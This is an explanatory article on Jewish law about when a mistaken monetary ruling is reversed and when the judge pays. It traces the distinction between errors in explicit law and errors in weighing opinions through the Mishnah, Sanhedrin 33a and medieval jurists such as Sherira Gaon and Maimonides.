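# Reopening mistaken rulings in Jewish law: errors in explicit law and errors in weighing opinions

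## Who judges, by which sources, and what a mistaken ruling is

Halakhah, the body of Jewish law, covers loans, damages and inheritance as well as food, marriage and the Sabbath. Rabbis and rabbinical courts apply it by working through a long series of texts, the oldest of them biblical. They sometimes rule wrongly, and for about eighteen centuries Jewish jurists have argued over whether the losing party can have the case heard again, whether money that has changed hands must be returned, and whether the judge personally owes anything.

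Much of the argument is about what kind of mistake the judge made. He may have contradicted settled law, or he may have chosen the less-followed side of an open dispute. The distinction depends on which texts are authoritative and on who was judging which kind of case, so this section covers those first.

### The layers of sources

Jewish legal writing has built up in layers, and the writers of each layer mostly took the earlier ones as given.

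| Layer | Date | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Torah | Moses, by tradition; most historians put its final form around the 5th century BCE | The first five books of the Hebrew Bible |
| Mishnah | About 200 CE | The first authoritative collection of rabbinic law, arranged by subject. Its sages are the *tannaim* (singular *tanna*) |
| Tosefta | Roughly the 3rd century | A companion collection of teachings by the tannaim, with less authority |
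| Talmud (here always the Babylonian one) | About 200 to 500 | Discussion of the Mishnah by later sages, the *amoraim* (singular *amora*). Tradition names Rav Ashi and Ravina as its editors |
| Geonim | 7th to 11th centuries | Heads of the Babylonian academies, who answered legal questions by letter |
| Medieval commentators and codifiers | 11th to 15th centuries | Among them Rashi, Isaac Alfasi, Maimonides (1138 to 1204) and the Rosh, Rabbi Asher ben Yehiel (about 1250 to 1327), whose son Jacob wrote the code known as the Tur |
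| Shulchan Arukh | 1563 | Joseph Karo's code of Jewish law. Moses Isserles, known as the Rema, soon added glosses |
| Commentators on the Shulchan Arukh | From about 1600 | Among them Joshua Falk and Shabbetai ha-Kohen, known as the Shakh |

Karo wrote his code in Safed, in Galilee, and followed Sephardic tradition; the Rema's glosses add Ashkenazic tradition. The last of the code's four parts, Choshen Mishpat, covers courts and property, and its chapter 25 covers judges' errors. The chapter's Hebrew heading means roughly "a judge who erred: when he reverses and when he pays". The online library Sefaria has the chapter in English with notes.

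Older sources generally rank higher. According to the notes in Sefaria's *דיין שטעה מתי חוזר ומתי משלם*, the sayings of Rav and Samuel, leading amoraim of the early third century, carry less weight than the Tosefta, and the Tosefta less than the Mishnah. Judges are still bound by lower-ranking sources. A judge who overlooks a saying of Rav may have erred just as badly as one who overlooks a line of the Mishnah, though jurists disagree about how far down the ranking this holds.

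The Talmud's form as an edited debate matters more for judicial error than its date. A typical passage opens with a paragraph of the Mishnah, moves through objections and replies, and often ends without a resolution. Sometimes a line records that the halakhah follows one named sage. Where no such line exists, the dispute stays formally open, but judges still have to decide cases, and over time most of them may settle on one side. The side they actually follow is called *general practice* (Aramaic *sugya de-alma*). It can exist without any text that commands it, so a judge can know the Talmud well and still miss it.

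### Courts and judges

An ordinary dispute over money goes to three judges, who need not be scholars. The amoraim disagreed about why. In the passage translated in *Sanhedrin 3*, on the Talmud study website Hadran, Rava takes up Rabbi Hanina's reason that the Sages made such cases easier to try so as not to lock the door on borrowers, since nobody would lend if collecting a debt meant assembling three experts. Rav Aha son of Rav Ika held that a single judge was enough by Torah law, and that the Sages raised the number to three because untrained men might otherwise set themselves up as judges.

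Samuel held that a judgment by two laymen was valid, though he called such a pair an arrogant court. Rabbi Abbahu held that it was invalid, and the codes follow him. Sefaria's *בכמה דינין דנין* (on how many judges a case needs) gives the text of Choshen Mishpat 3 with notes. Under that chapter, a decision by fewer than three judges does not bind anyone, even if they got the law right. Karo makes exceptions if the litigants accepted the judges or if the judge was a publicly recognised expert.

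Even a lay court needs some learning. The Rema, following the Rosh, assumes that any three people will include one who has picked up the reasoning behind the civil law. If none of them has, they may not judge, though they may write down each side's claims and send them to someone who can judge. The Shakh lets even three ignorant men judge if both litigants expressly agree to them. When the defendant objects to the plaintiff's choice of judges, each side picks one and those two pick the third, but the Rema denies the defendant that option in a town with permanent judges.

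Sherira Gaon, who led one of the Babylonian academies in the tenth century, defined an *expert judge* (Hebrew *mumheh*) as someone who is versed in Mishnah and Talmud, is skilled at weighing one opinion against another, has studied legal texts for years, and has been examined repeatedly without giving a wrong decision. An expert may hear money cases alone, although the Sages wanted him to seat others beside him. The Rema rules that in his day no expert may judge alone against a litigant's will. The Shakh adds that the title still matters, because a recognised expert who errs does not have to repay the loss.

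A licence from the exilarch, the head of Babylonian Jewry, could strengthen a judge's position. Maimonides treats the exilarchs as standing in the place of kings, so a fit judge with their licence could summon litigants anywhere, willing or not. But a licence could not make an unfit judge fit. Maimonides compares it to dedicating a blemished animal for the altar, where no holiness takes effect. Medieval and early modern rabbis faced a similar problem when non-Jewish rulers appointed Jewish judges. The Rema writes that a king's appointment has no force by itself, though a community may choose to accept the man because of it. He also records a view that the appointment does help if the appointee is learned and can reason.

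The other is *acceptance*, the agreement of both litigants to be bound by this judge. This can be informal. In a story in the Jerusalem Talmud, the shorter Talmud from the Land of Israel, Rabbi Abbahu sits alone in a synagogue in Caesarea. His students remind him that he had taught them never to judge alone. He replies that people see him sitting by himself and bring him their cases anyway, so it is as though they had accepted him. The Shakh, however, advised judges of his own time not to sit alone, even with the litigants' agreement, unless they knew the subject well or first announced that they were not competent in strict law and would not be liable for a mistake.

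Two facts about the judge keep coming up in the law of error: whether he was an expert, and whether he was licensed or the litigants had accepted him. A layman with neither a licence nor the litigants' acceptance is hardly a judge. Maimonides classes him with men who take things by force, and either litigant may have the case heard properly elsewhere.

### Money, ritual and capital cases

In a *monetary case*, two people want the same money, or one wants compensation from the other. A *ritual case* usually begins when someone asks a rabbi whether a chicken is kosher or a vessel pure, and there is no opponent. The answer can still be expensive, because an owner who is told that food is forbidden throws it away. The Mishnah mentions a judge who wrongly declared a pure thing impure in the same sentence as one who made the wrong litigant pay.

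Capital cases have much stricter procedures than monetary cases. *Mishnayos Sanhedrin Perek 4 Mishnah 1* requires twenty-three judges for a capital case and three for a monetary one. In a capital case, a majority of one is enough to acquit, but a conviction requires a majority of two and must wait until the next day. A monetary ruling can be reversed in either direction, while a capital verdict can be reversed only to acquit, apart from narrow exceptions. Jewish courts lost the power to execute in antiquity, and the rule on reversing capital verdicts now matters mainly as a contrast with the monetary rule.

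The contrast arises because reopening a conviction to spare the accused takes nothing from a rival litigant, while in a money dispute, as the amoraim observe in the Talmud's discussion of this Mishnah, clearing one litigant means finding against the other. The original winner has usually relied on the result, and either he or the judge must pay for any correction.

### Two kinds of error

The English translation of that Mishnah has the court rehearing a monetary case "if new evidence arises", but those words are not in the Hebrew. Obadiah of Bartenura, the fifteenth-century commentator whose notes accompany the text, explains that the judges finished the case and then found that they had erred. New evidence is a separate problem, because if a witness turns up a month later, the judge may still have applied the law correctly to the facts he had. The judicial error that concerned the Talmud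 and the codes is a mistake about the law itself, and it takes two forms.

An *explicit-law error* (Hebrew *ta'ah bi-devar mishnah*, "erred in a matter of Mishnah") is a ruling that contradicts a settled source the judge had forgotten or never knew. A *weighing error* (*ta'ah be-shikkul ha-da'at*) is a ruling that follows one side of an undecided dispute when general practice follows the other.

Suppose Dana leaves her bicycle with a neighbour, who looks after it as a favour, and thieves take it from his locked shed. Under the Mishnah, an unpaid keeper who swears that he was not careless owes nothing. The judge forgets this and orders the neighbour to pay. This is an error in explicit law, because anyone can show him the rule in the Mishnah.

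A made-up dispute illustrates a weighing error. Two amoraim disagree over whether the landlord or the tenant pays for a broken lock, the Talmud does not decide between them, and judges everywhere come to charge the landlord. A judge who does not know of this practice reads both opinions, finds the second more convincing and charges the tenant. He has made a weighing error, even though he contradicted no explicit text.

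In *Taking Precedent Seriously*, an essay on how far past rulings constrain a rabbi, Mark Washofsky asks why a ruling against general practice counts as an error. He answers that litigants reasonably expect the judge to decide as most judges in their community do, and the judge expects this of himself. He relies on Maimonides, who describes the erring judge as one who did not *know* that practice had gone the other way. If Washofsky is right, both kinds of error are failures of knowledge, and a judge who knows the general practice and deliberately departs from it, with proofs, is in a different position.

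The formula that a ruling is void if it errs in explicit law but stands if it errs in weighing opinions is one position among several, so quoting it as the rule means taking a side in a dispute. On the Talmud page that every later discussion starts from, which Sefaria gives in translation, Rav Sheshet reports almost exactly this formula in the name of Rav Assi. Washofsky's summary of the law is similar, but adds that the judge who made the weighing error compensates the loser. Rav Sheshet was answering a contradiction between two passages of the Mishnah, and other amoraim on the same page answered it in other ways. Maimonides reverses a weighing error too, if the judge was an expert who had a licence or whom the litigants had accepted.

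### The questions in order

Someone who thinks a ruling was wrong has six questions to answer. Their order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. **Was it a ruling at all?** The chapter on judges' errors covers experts, laymen whom the litigants accepted, and courts of three laymen, according to Falk's note in Sefaria. If one or two laymen decided the case without acceptance, there is nothing to reverse, and the litigants can start again even if the decision happened to be correct.
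2. **Which kind of error was it?** This means looking for a source that settles the point. If there is none, the next thing to establish is whether judges generally follow one side.
3. **Which sources count as settled?** The answer can change the previous one. Karo includes the Mishnah, the Talmud and the rulings of the codifiers. The wider the list, the more mistakes become explicit-law errors and the fewer remain matters of weighing.
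4. **Can the loss be undone?** A ruling may be reversible when the money is not. Karo's examples are a winner who has gone abroad, one too powerful or stubborn to hand the money back, and kosher meat that the owner has already fed to the dogs on the judge's word.
5. **Who pays, if it cannot?** Here the judge's expertise, licence and acceptance return, along with a further fact: whether the property was *handed over by the judge*, meaning that he took it from one litigant and gave it to the other himself, beyond pronouncing the ruling.
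6. **Who may reopen it?** Washofsky holds that Talmudic law has no system of appeals, and that reversal comes when the court that ruled learns of its own mistake. Rav Nahman, on the same Talmud page as Rav Sheshet, makes reversal depend on whether a court greater in wisdom and number exists, which is at least harder to square with that picture.

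## How the Talmud reached the distinction

The distinction between explicit-law errors and weighing errors came out of an attempt to reconcile two paragraphs of the Mishnah. The amoraim assumed that the Mishnah did not contradict itself, so when two paragraphs seemed to conflict, they looked for a difference between the cases. On Sanhedrin 33a (the front of leaf 33 of the tractate on courts), four amoraim from around 300 CE each propose a difference. Only Rav Sheshet's is based on the kind of mistake the judge made.

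### The two paragraphs

Under Mishnah Sanhedrin 4:1, a court reverses a mistaken monetary ruling in either direction. Under Mishnah Bekhorot 4:4, if a judge exempts a litigant who owes money, charges one who does not, or gets a question of purity wrong, his ruling stands and he pays with his own money. An expert recognised by the court does not have to pay.

Bekhorot is the tractate on firstborn animals, which belong to the priests. A priest may have a firstborn calf or lamb slaughtered for ordinary meat only if it has a permanent blemish that a qualified person has confirmed. In the paragraph's opening case, an unqualified man inspects the animal and somebody slaughters it on his word. The priest must bury the meat, and the unqualified man pays him half the value of a large animal or a quarter of the value of a small one. According to the commentary in *Mishnayos Bechoros Perek 4 Mishnah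 4*, he pays only part because nobody knows what the priest lost, since an expert might have permitted the animal or found no blemish. The fraction is lower for a sheep because sheep are more trouble to look after, and he has saved the priest that trouble.

The mistaken judge comes next. Tosafot, the medieval French and German glosses printed beside the Talmud's text, take him to be judging alone, since the cases before and after his also involve individuals. Steinsaltz Center's *Bekhorot Daf 28b* includes the gloss. None of the amoraim on Sanhedrin 33a tries to reconcile the two paragraphs by appealing to the number of judges.

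If a court could take the money back, the judge would have no loss to compensate. His duty to pay therefore implies that the ruling stands, and much of the argument on the page depends on that inference.

### Expertise and greater courts

Rav Yosef answered that Sanhedrin 4:1 is about an expert judge and Bekhorot 4:4 about a judge who is not an expert. A court reverses the expert's mistake, while the non-expert's ruling stands and he pays for the mistake. This looks backwards, because the less competent judge's decision is the more final one. The study site Dafyomi.co.il explains that when an expert takes back a ruling, people can be confident that his second answer is right, whereas a non-expert may have been right the first time.

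An anonymous objector then points to the next line of Bekhorot, where the expert is exempt from paying. If the court had reversed the expert's ruling, the loser would have his money back and the expert would need no exemption. So the expert's ruling must stand as well, contrary to what Rav Yosef said.

According to Rav Nahman, a court greater than the first "in wisdom and number" reverses the ruling, and if there is no such court, the ruling stands. A footnote in the Soncino Press translation, *Babylonian Talmud*, compares the greater court to a court of appeal. The footnotes add that without a greater court, a litigant may oppose the reversal. The meaning of "number" is unclear, and the translation in Sefaria takes it to mean the number of students. Nobody on the page objects to Rav Nahman's answer or develops it.

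Translators and teachers disagree about whether Rav Nahman was replacing Rav Yosef's answer or repairing it. In Sefaria's translation, he offers "a different explanation". In Dafyomi.co.il's reading, he replies to the objection by keeping Rav Yosef's distinction and adding a further one among experts. The Soncino footnotes support this reading, as does AllDaf's *Sanhedrin Daf 33*, a lecture summary that treats the two views as a single answer.

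Dafyomi.co.il places Rav Sheshet's answer under Rav Yosef's in the same way, and this placement could change the outcome of a case. If a layman rules wrongly because he forgot a rule in the Mishnah, a court reverses his ruling if Rav Sheshet's answer is independent. If the answer only subdivides the rulings of experts, the layman's ruling stands and he pays.

### Rav Sheshet and the kind of error

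Rav Sheshet said that the judge in Sanhedrin 4:1 had erred in a matter of Mishnah, and that the judge in Bekhorot 4:4 had erred in weighing opinions. He is the only one of the four who cited an earlier authority for his answer, Rav Assi, from whom he had heard the formula.

His answer fits the line that refuted Rav Yosef's. If all of Bekhorot 4:4 is about errors in weighing opinions, the ruling stands whoever the judge was. The loser does not get his money back, so it makes sense to ask whether the judge must compensate him, and to answer that an expert need not.

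Taken literally, "a matter of Mishnah" would cover one book. About a century after Rav Sheshet, Ravina asked Rav Ashi whether it also covered less authoritative sources. Rav Ashi said that it included a judge who overlooked a teaching of Rabbi Hiyya and Rabbi Oshaya, to whom tradition ascribes the Tosefta, and one who overlooked a saying of Rav and Samuel. Ravina then asked, "Even mine and yours?" Rav Ashi asked in return whether the two of them were reed cutters in the bog, meaning that their own statements counted too. The Soncino footnote explains reed cutters as people of no importance, and Dafyomi.co.il translates the phrase as "loafers".

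Rav Ashi gave no argument beyond the retort. He seems to have thought that judges should know what the leading scholars of their day have said, and that even recent statements could bind them. The exchange extended the category of explicit law from the Mishnah, a book of about 200 CE, to the opinions of two living men. Neither of them asked about future scholars, and medieval jurists disagreed about whether later rulings belong in the same category.

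The exchange also leaves a puzzle, because Rav and Samuel often disagreed. If contradicting either of them always voided a ruling, no judge could safely side with one against the other.

### Rav Papa's definition

Rav Papa, a generation before Rav Ashi, had defined the other category, weighing errors, in a way that removes the puzzle. Such an error occurs, for example, when two tannaim or two amoraim disagree, nobody has stated that the halakha follows either, and the judge happens to act on one opinion while general practice follows the other.

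If nobody disputes a saying of Rav, a judge who overlooks it has made an explicit-law error. If Samuel disputes it and the Talmud does not decide between them, choosing the less-followed side is at most a weighing error. If judges have never settled on one side, Rav Papa's definition does not apply, because there is no prevailing view for the judge to depart from.

Rav Papa's definition of a weighing error includes disputes between tannaim, so a judge can make one over a line of the Mishnah itself. A ruling that contradicts a disputed line of the Mishnah can therefore stand, while one that contradicts an undisputed remark by Rav Ashi can be void, even though he lived three centuries after some of those disputes. "A matter of Mishnah" had come to mean settled law, whatever its source.

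The manuscripts and early commentators do not agree on Rav Papa's last condition. In the text that Sefaria prints, the Aramaic is *sugya de-shma'ta*, the course of the discussion. According to the Soncino footnote, Rashi and others had a reading that meant the practice of most judges, and the commentary in *Mishnayos Bechoros* has *sugya de-alma*, the course of the world. Sefaria's translation combines the two meanings, so that "the discussion of the halakha" goes the other way, "i.e., most judges rule" against him. Later jurists had to choose between the two meanings, which determined whether a person would check for the error by studying which way the Talmud's own argument leans or by finding out what courts do.

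### Rabbi Tarfon's cow

The objection to Rav Sheshet comes from the story that follows the judge's case in Bekhorot 4:4. Rabbi Tarfon, a tanna active around 100 CE, ruled that a cow whose womb had been cut out was a *tereifa*, an animal with a defect that will kill it within twelve months, which makes its meat forbidden. It was fed to dogs. In the version on Sanhedrin 33a, the cow belonged to the household of Menahem, though the Mishnah in Bekhorot names no owner.

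The case then came before the Sages at Yavneh, the seat of rabbinic leadership after the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70 CE, and they permitted the cow. They relied on Theodos the physician, who said that no cow or sow left Alexandria in Egypt until the people there had removed its womb so that it could not breed. According to the commentary in *Mishnayos Bechoros*, Alexandrian animals were excellent and sold at a high price, and the sellers wanted other kingdoms to keep needing to buy them. Since the animals lived on after the operation, losing a womb could not be a fatal defect.

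Rabbi Tarfon said, "Your donkey is gone, Tarfon," meaning that he would have to sell it to pay for the cow. Rabbi Akiva told him that he was exempt from paying because he was an expert.

According to the commentary's Hebrew, an expert is exempt because the loser cannot ask him why he judged a case without knowing the law. Torah in Motion's *Bechorot 28 Donkeys for Sale* gives a policy reason instead, that some mistakes are inevitable and people would be afraid to enter a profession that made them pay for every one. AllDaf reports that the Tashbetz, a medieval rabbi, also concluded that a judge who errs and pays may go on judging, since great tannaim and amoraim erred too, and that only negligence could disqualify him.

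Rav Hamnuna thought that Rabbi Akiva's reply refuted Rav Sheshet. His reasoning, with the steps filled in, runs as follows:

1. A paragraph in the Mishnah's tractate Hullin permits an animal whose womb has gone, so Rabbi Tarfon had contradicted the Mishnah.
2. If Rav Sheshet is right, that made his ruling void.
3. A judge whose ruling was void has done nothing, and owes nothing.
4. Rabbi Akiva should therefore have told him that he had erred in a matter of Mishnah. Instead he relied on Rabbi Tarfon's expertise, which would matter only if the ruling stood.
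5. So rulings that contradict the Mishnah stand, and Rav Sheshet is wrong.

The anonymous editors answer that Rabbi Akiva had two reasons. Rabbi Tarfon had erred in a matter of Mishnah, so his ruling was reversed. And even if he had erred in weighing opinions, he was an expert and would not have had to pay. The commentary explains that he would have needed this exemption because he could not have withdrawn his prohibition after such an error, and so would have caused the loss.

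This answer makes the story consistent with Rav Sheshet's view but not evidence for it, because Rabbi Akiva gives only one reason in the Mishnah, the expert's exemption, and the editors had to supply the other. The Talmud's discussion in Bekhorot contains the same objection, without attributing it to Rav Hamnuna, and the same answer.

The first step also has a difficulty that nobody in the Talmud's discussion raises. Rabbi Tarfon lived about a century before the Mishnah was compiled, and the Sages at Yavneh relied on a physician's evidence, which they would hardly have needed if everyone already knew the rule. Teachers may already have been passing the rule on orally when Rabbi Tarfon ruled. If they were not, he broke no settled law, and the editors judged him by a text he could not have consulted.

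### A void ruling and a dead cow

Rav Nahman bar Yitzhak, a later amora than the Rav Nahman who spoke of greater courts, could not see how the cow was relevant to the question. The dogs had eaten it, so the owner could not get it back whether or not the ruling was reversed.

Rava defended the third step of the objection. If the cow were still there, he said, Rabbi Tarfon's ruling would be void and he would have done nothing, so he had done nothing in this case either. Whether a ruling is void depends on the mistake, not on whether the property still exists.

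The result is hard on the owner. The Soncino footnote calls it his misfortune to have followed the ruling, and the translation on the Steinsaltz Center's page says he "caused his own loss" by acting on a ruling with no validity. The result also means that a judge who contradicts the Mishnah may be better off than one who misreads an open dispute, since the second judge must be an expert to escape paying.

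Rava's reasoning works only if Rabbi Tarfon did not kill the cow or feed it to the dogs himself. The Hebrew says "Rabbi Tarfon fed it to the dogs," which reads as though he did. Sefaria's translation and the Soncino footnote explain that the questioner fed the cow to the dogs because of the ruling. According to AllDaf, Tosafot also read the phrase as describing a result of the ruling.

The two tractates also differ on what made Rabbi Tarfon exempt. In Bekhorot he is an expert "for the court", which the commentary there takes to mean that a court had authorised him. In the story as Sanhedrin 33a quotes it, he is an expert "for the public", which suggests reputation. But when Rava restates Rabbi Akiva's reply a few lines later, the phrase is again "for the court". The page does not settle whether a judge whom everyone respects but no court has authorised is exempt.

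### Rav Hisda and the judge's own hand

Rav Hisda answers that the judge in Bekhorot 4:4 handed over the property himself, so his ruling stands and he pays for the loss. The judge in Sanhedrin 4:1 only pronounced his ruling, so it is reversed.

That fits a judge who charges the wrong man and collects the money. But Bekhorot also discusses a judge who exempts someone who owes money, in which case nothing changes hands. The editors first reply that saying "you are exempt" counts as handing over the money, because it confirms the defendant in possession of what the claimant wants.

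This reply resolves the difficulty in Bekhorot but conflicts with Sanhedrin 4:1, under which courts reverse monetary rulings in both directions. If every exemption counts as handed over by the judge, no court can reverse one. The editors then try reading "both directions" as a description of a single reversal, which favours one litigant and therefore goes against the other.

Sanhedrin 4:1 pairs this with the rule for capital cases, where a court reverses only in favour of the accused, so the new reading has to work there too. Under that reading, a court would reopen a conviction only if the acquittal harmed nobody. The only person it could harm is the blood avenger, the murder victim's nearest relative, who wants the killer dead. The editors ask whether a court should really execute a man for the avenger's sake when it now has reason to acquit him. They also point out that "both for exemption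 and for liability" is plainly two statements. The discussion ends with the word *kashya*, "this is difficult".

A *kashya* is not a formal refutation. According to AllDaf, the Ran (Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century Catalan commentator) softened this one by suggesting that Rav Hisda could fall back on Rav Sheshet's distinction for the rulings that his own does not cover.

Ravina had a simpler solution. Suppose a creditor holds the debtor's cloak as a pledge (security for the loan). The judge wrongly decides that the debtor owes nothing, takes the cloak from the creditor and returns it to the debtor. This judge has physically handed over property while exempting someone, so there is no need to treat a spoken ruling as equivalent to doing so. A judge who says "you are exempt" when there is no pledge has handed over nothing, so his ruling can be reversed, and Sanhedrin 4:1 again applies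 in both directions. Rashi says in his commentary, which Steinsaltz Center's *Sanhedrin Daf 33b* prints beside the text, that Ravina's purpose was to restore Rav Hisda's answer.

The passage also describes the judge acting physically in the purity cases. A judge who declared pure food to be impure touched it with a *sheretz*, one of the small creatures whose carcasses convey impurity. Rashi explains that he did this to remove any doubt, and so ruined food that had been pure until then. A judge who declared impure produce to be pure mixed it with the owner's other produce and spoiled all of it. Tosafot record an objection by Rabbenu Ephraim that someone who accidentally makes another person's food impure owes nothing. Tosafot answer that the judge is treated as having acted deliberately, because he was not obliged to do it with his own hands.

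In Bekhorot 28b, Ravina's pledge answers a different question. The editors ask why the judge pays at all, since he seems to have caused the loss only indirectly, and only Rabbi Meir held people liable for indirect damage. Rabbi Ile'a replies in Rav's name that the judge handed the property over himself, and Ravina adds the pledge to explain the case of the wrongly exempted debtor. Handing over the property therefore explains why the judge is liable in one tractate and why his ruling stands in the other. A jurist could accept the point about liability without accepting Rav Hisda's rule about reversal.

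### The answers applied to two cases

The four answers can give different results for the same dispute. Dana's neighbour lost because the judge forgot a rule in the Mishnah, and the tenant with the broken lock lost because the judge did not know the general practice. The table covers each answer separately.

| Whose answer | The neighbour's case | The tenant's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rav Yosef | Goes back if the judge was an expert | Goes back if the judge was an expert |
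| Rav Nahman | Goes back if there is a greater court | Goes back if there is a greater court |
| Rav Sheshet | Goes back | Stands |
| Rav Hisda | Goes back unless the judge himself took the neighbour's money and gave it to Dana | Goes back unless the judge himself took the tenant's money and gave it to the landlord |

Only Rav Sheshet's answer separates the two cases by the kind of mistake the judge made. The others depend on facts about the judge, the available courts or the way the money moved, which someone could establish without knowing what the mistake was.

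### What the page leaves open

No one on the Talmud page says which answer is the law. The summary in Hadran's *Sanhedrin 33* lists three approaches, each of which raises difficulties that the Talmud resolves. An answer may still be wrong even if the objections to it are resolved, and the answers are compatible with one another. A jurist could hold that the type of error decides whether a ruling stands, while the judge's expertise and whether he carried out the ruling himself decide who pays. The codes combine several of the answers in this way.

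Rav Papa introduced his definition with "for example", and his example is a dispute between two named authorities. Many bad rulings involve no such dispute. A judge may know all the relevant texts but draw a poor inference from them, or apply a sound rule to a situation it does not fit. He has contradicted no explicit source, and no two sages have disagreed about the point, so his error does not clearly fit either of Rav Sheshet's two categories.

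Rav Assi's Hebrew verb, *hozer* ("goes back"), is also ambiguous, because its subject could be the judge or the ruling. The Soncino translators wrote that the decision "is reversed", but a few lines later, in the argument over the cow, they wrote that a judge "may revoke" it. If the judge goes back, the correction might depend on his willingness to admit the mistake. If the ruling goes back by itself, the loser could perhaps ignore it or take the matter to someone else.

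Rav Assi also does not say at what point a weighing error becomes final. If the judge who charged the tenant learns about the general practice that same afternoon, before the tenant has paid anything, Rav Hisda would let him change his mind because no money has moved. Rav Assi's words, read strictly, would hold him to the ruling.

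## Telling an explicit-law error from a weighing error

Rav Sheshet's distinction is useful only if someone can tell which kind of mistake a judge made. The Talmud lists sources for explicit-law errors and gives one example of a weighing error, but it defines neither. Medieval jurists supplied differing definitions, so a ruling that is void under one can be final under another.

### What "a matter of Mishnah" covers

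In the printed Talmud, Ravina asks Rav Ashi whether "a matter of Mishnah" also covers the sayings of later scholars. Haim Shapira (2022), in *Shikkul ha-Da'at*, a Hebrew article on judicial discretion in the Talmud, works from a Yemenite manuscript in which Rav Hamnuna asks the question and Rav Sheshet himself answers it. The Munich and Florence manuscripts have the same two names. If these manuscripts are right, Rav Sheshet already took the phrase to mean any law that the sages had settled, and nobody widened the category a century later. The Hebrew allows this reading, because in the oldest rabbinic sources *mishnah* means the whole of the oral teaching. It became mainly the name of one book only later.

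Amoraim in the Land of Israel disagreed about which mistaken rulings courts should reverse. In a passage of the Jerusalem Talmud that Shapira analyses, Rabbi Yirmeyah sorts mistakes into those against the law of the Torah, those against the law of the sages, and those in weighing opinions. He says everyone agrees that courts reverse the first kind and let the last stand. Rabbi Yohanan and Resh Lakish, two leading scholars of the third century, disagreed about the second kind. Resh Lakish would reverse the ruling, and Rabbi Yohanan would let it stand because, according to Shapira, he thought a judge could depart from a rabbinic rule when the circumstances called for it. Rav Assi, whose formula Rav Sheshet quoted, was Rabbi Yohanan's student but sided with Resh Lakish.

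In another passage of the Jerusalem Talmud, the Hebrew phrase for weighing seems to mean a type of hearing in which the litigants agreed in advance to accept whatever the judge thought right. They could instead ask for "Torah judgment", under which he had to follow the halakhah. On this reading, which Shapira takes from the historian Gedaliah Alon, any mistake in a hearing under Torah law sends the case back, whether or not a clear rule existed. Older commentators instead read the Babylonian distinction into the passage, but that makes it hard to see why the litigants' consent matters.

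Scholars also disagree about whether an explicit-law error requires ignorance. Hanina Ben Menahem, a scholar of Jewish law at the Hebrew University, argued that a judge who knew the law and chose to depart from it has made no error, so his ruling stands. Shapira replies that Bekhorot 4:4 describes the mistake only by its result, and that Resh Lakish once overturned a ruling without asking what the judges had known. He knows of no Talmudic example in which a mistake in law means not knowing it. Shapira's reading fits the Talmud better, since Rav Hamnuna's objection about the cow also depends only on whether Rabbi Tarfon contradicted the Mishnah. Maimonides, however, made ignorance part of his definitions.

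### General practice as what most judges do

Rav Papa's example of a weighing error depends on general practice, which Rashi, in eleventh-century France, explains as what most judges do. If seven of the ten courts in a region make the landlord pay for a broken lock and three make the tenant pay, a judge who makes the tenant pay without knowing about the seven has made a weighing error.

This definition makes the error fairly easy to check, because someone can ask the courts what they do without deciding which of the two amoraim had the better argument. But Rashi's majority needs a boundary, because most judges in Troyes might charge the landlord while most judges in Baghdad charge the tenant. Washofsky grounds the rule in what litigants expect of judges in their own community, which gives one way to draw that boundary. The same ruling would also stop being an error if two of the seven courts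 switched sides, even if nobody had found a new argument.

Isaac ben Abba Mari, a twelfth-century Provençal jurist, wrote that where two amoraim disagree and the Talmudic discussion leans towards one of them, a judge may follow either without erring. That is hard to reconcile with Rav Papa, who gave this situation as his example of an error.

### Sherira's roots and branches

Sherira Gaon, a tenth-century academy head, based his account of both errors on comparing new cases with old ones. The legal historian Joseph David translates the passage in *Legal Comparability and Cultural Identity* (2010).

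According to Sherira, a judge errs in explicit law when a case resembles a "root", meaning an established tradition or ruling, but he does not know this and compares the case to a different root. He errs in weighing when the case is a "branch" that resembles no established ruling, and he compares it to a root with which it has nothing in common.

Suppose that this time the neighbour has borrowed Dana's bicycle, and thieves take it along with a basket that she left strapped to the back and that he never used. A borrower has to pay for theft, but an unpaid keeper who was not careless does not. If no source mentions such a basket, the judge must decide whether it is more like the borrowed bicycle or more like something left for safekeeping. If it is really more like something left for safekeeping, and the judge makes the neighbour pay for it because he did not see this, Sherira would call that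 an explicit-law error, even though no text deals with baskets.

David suggests that Sherira uses "root" and "branch" in an unusual way. A "root" is a ruling whose resemblances to other cases exist before any judge looks for them, so a judge who misses a resemblance contradicts existing law. The resemblances of a "branch" are not settled in advance, so a poor comparison contradicts no existing law, and courts can tolerate it.

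Sherira's account has the strong advantage of covering bad comparisons, which Rav Papa's example leaves out. But it makes explicit-law errors harder to prove. Anybody could once demonstrate such an error by opening a book, whereas now somebody has to decide which resemblance is the real one, and two competent judges could disagree about the basket. The account can also seem to treat the worse mistake more leniently. A judge who chooses the second-best of two plausible comparisons has his ruling overturned, while one who compares the case to something wholly unlike it keeps his. Sherira would presumably reply that only the first judge had a right answer available to him.

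The passage also does not obviously cover Rav Papa's own case, because a judge who follows one amora against another has not compared anything. *Freedom and Constraint in the Jewish Judicial Process* (Lamm and Kirschenbaum, 1979) reports that the overwhelming majority of later legal literature kept Rav Papa's narrow definition of weighing errors.

### Maimonides' two accounts

Maimonides defined the errors in his commentary on the Mishnah, finished around 1168, and again about ten years later in his code, the Mishneh Torah.

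The commentary on Bekhorot 4:4 defines an explicit-law error as one about a transmitted text that the judge forgot or never learned. A weighing error is about a matter that depends on analogy, where the judge's ruling is possible but goes against the usual practice. This second definition keeps Rav Papa's standard of practice and applies it to reasoning by analogy, whereas Sherira had asked whether the analogy was true.

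Maimonides then says that this was the situation before the Talmud was edited, and that there is less room for such an error in his own time. A judge whose ruling contradicts the Talmud has erred in explicit law. If nothing in the Talmud contradicts him and his inference is plausible, nobody can establish that he was wrong, even if there are arguments against the inference, "for his analogy is possible".

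So under the commentary, the judge who decides about the basket is safe whichever comparison he makes, provided it is reasonable. Sherira would want to know which comparison was correct, while Maimonides asks only whether the judge's comparison could be correct.

In the wording David translates, Maimonides says that the possibility of weighing errors has diminished since the Talmud. David takes him to mean that it has been abolished, but there is reason to accept the milder wording. Cases like Rav Papa's example could still arise after the Talmud was finished, because its editors left many disputes undecided and judges went on forming habits about them. Maimonides' statement that a judge errs in explicit law if the opposite is "in the Talmud" should also be read more narrowly. Taken literally, it would apply to any judge who followed one amora in an open dispute, because the other amora's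 opinion is in the Talmud too. Maimonides probably meant that the Talmud contains an opposing decision.

Chapter 6 of the laws of Sanhedrin in the Mishneh Torah contains neither the analogy nor the remark about history. There, explicit-law errors are errors about things that are "revealed and known", such as laws stated in the Mishnah or the Talmud.

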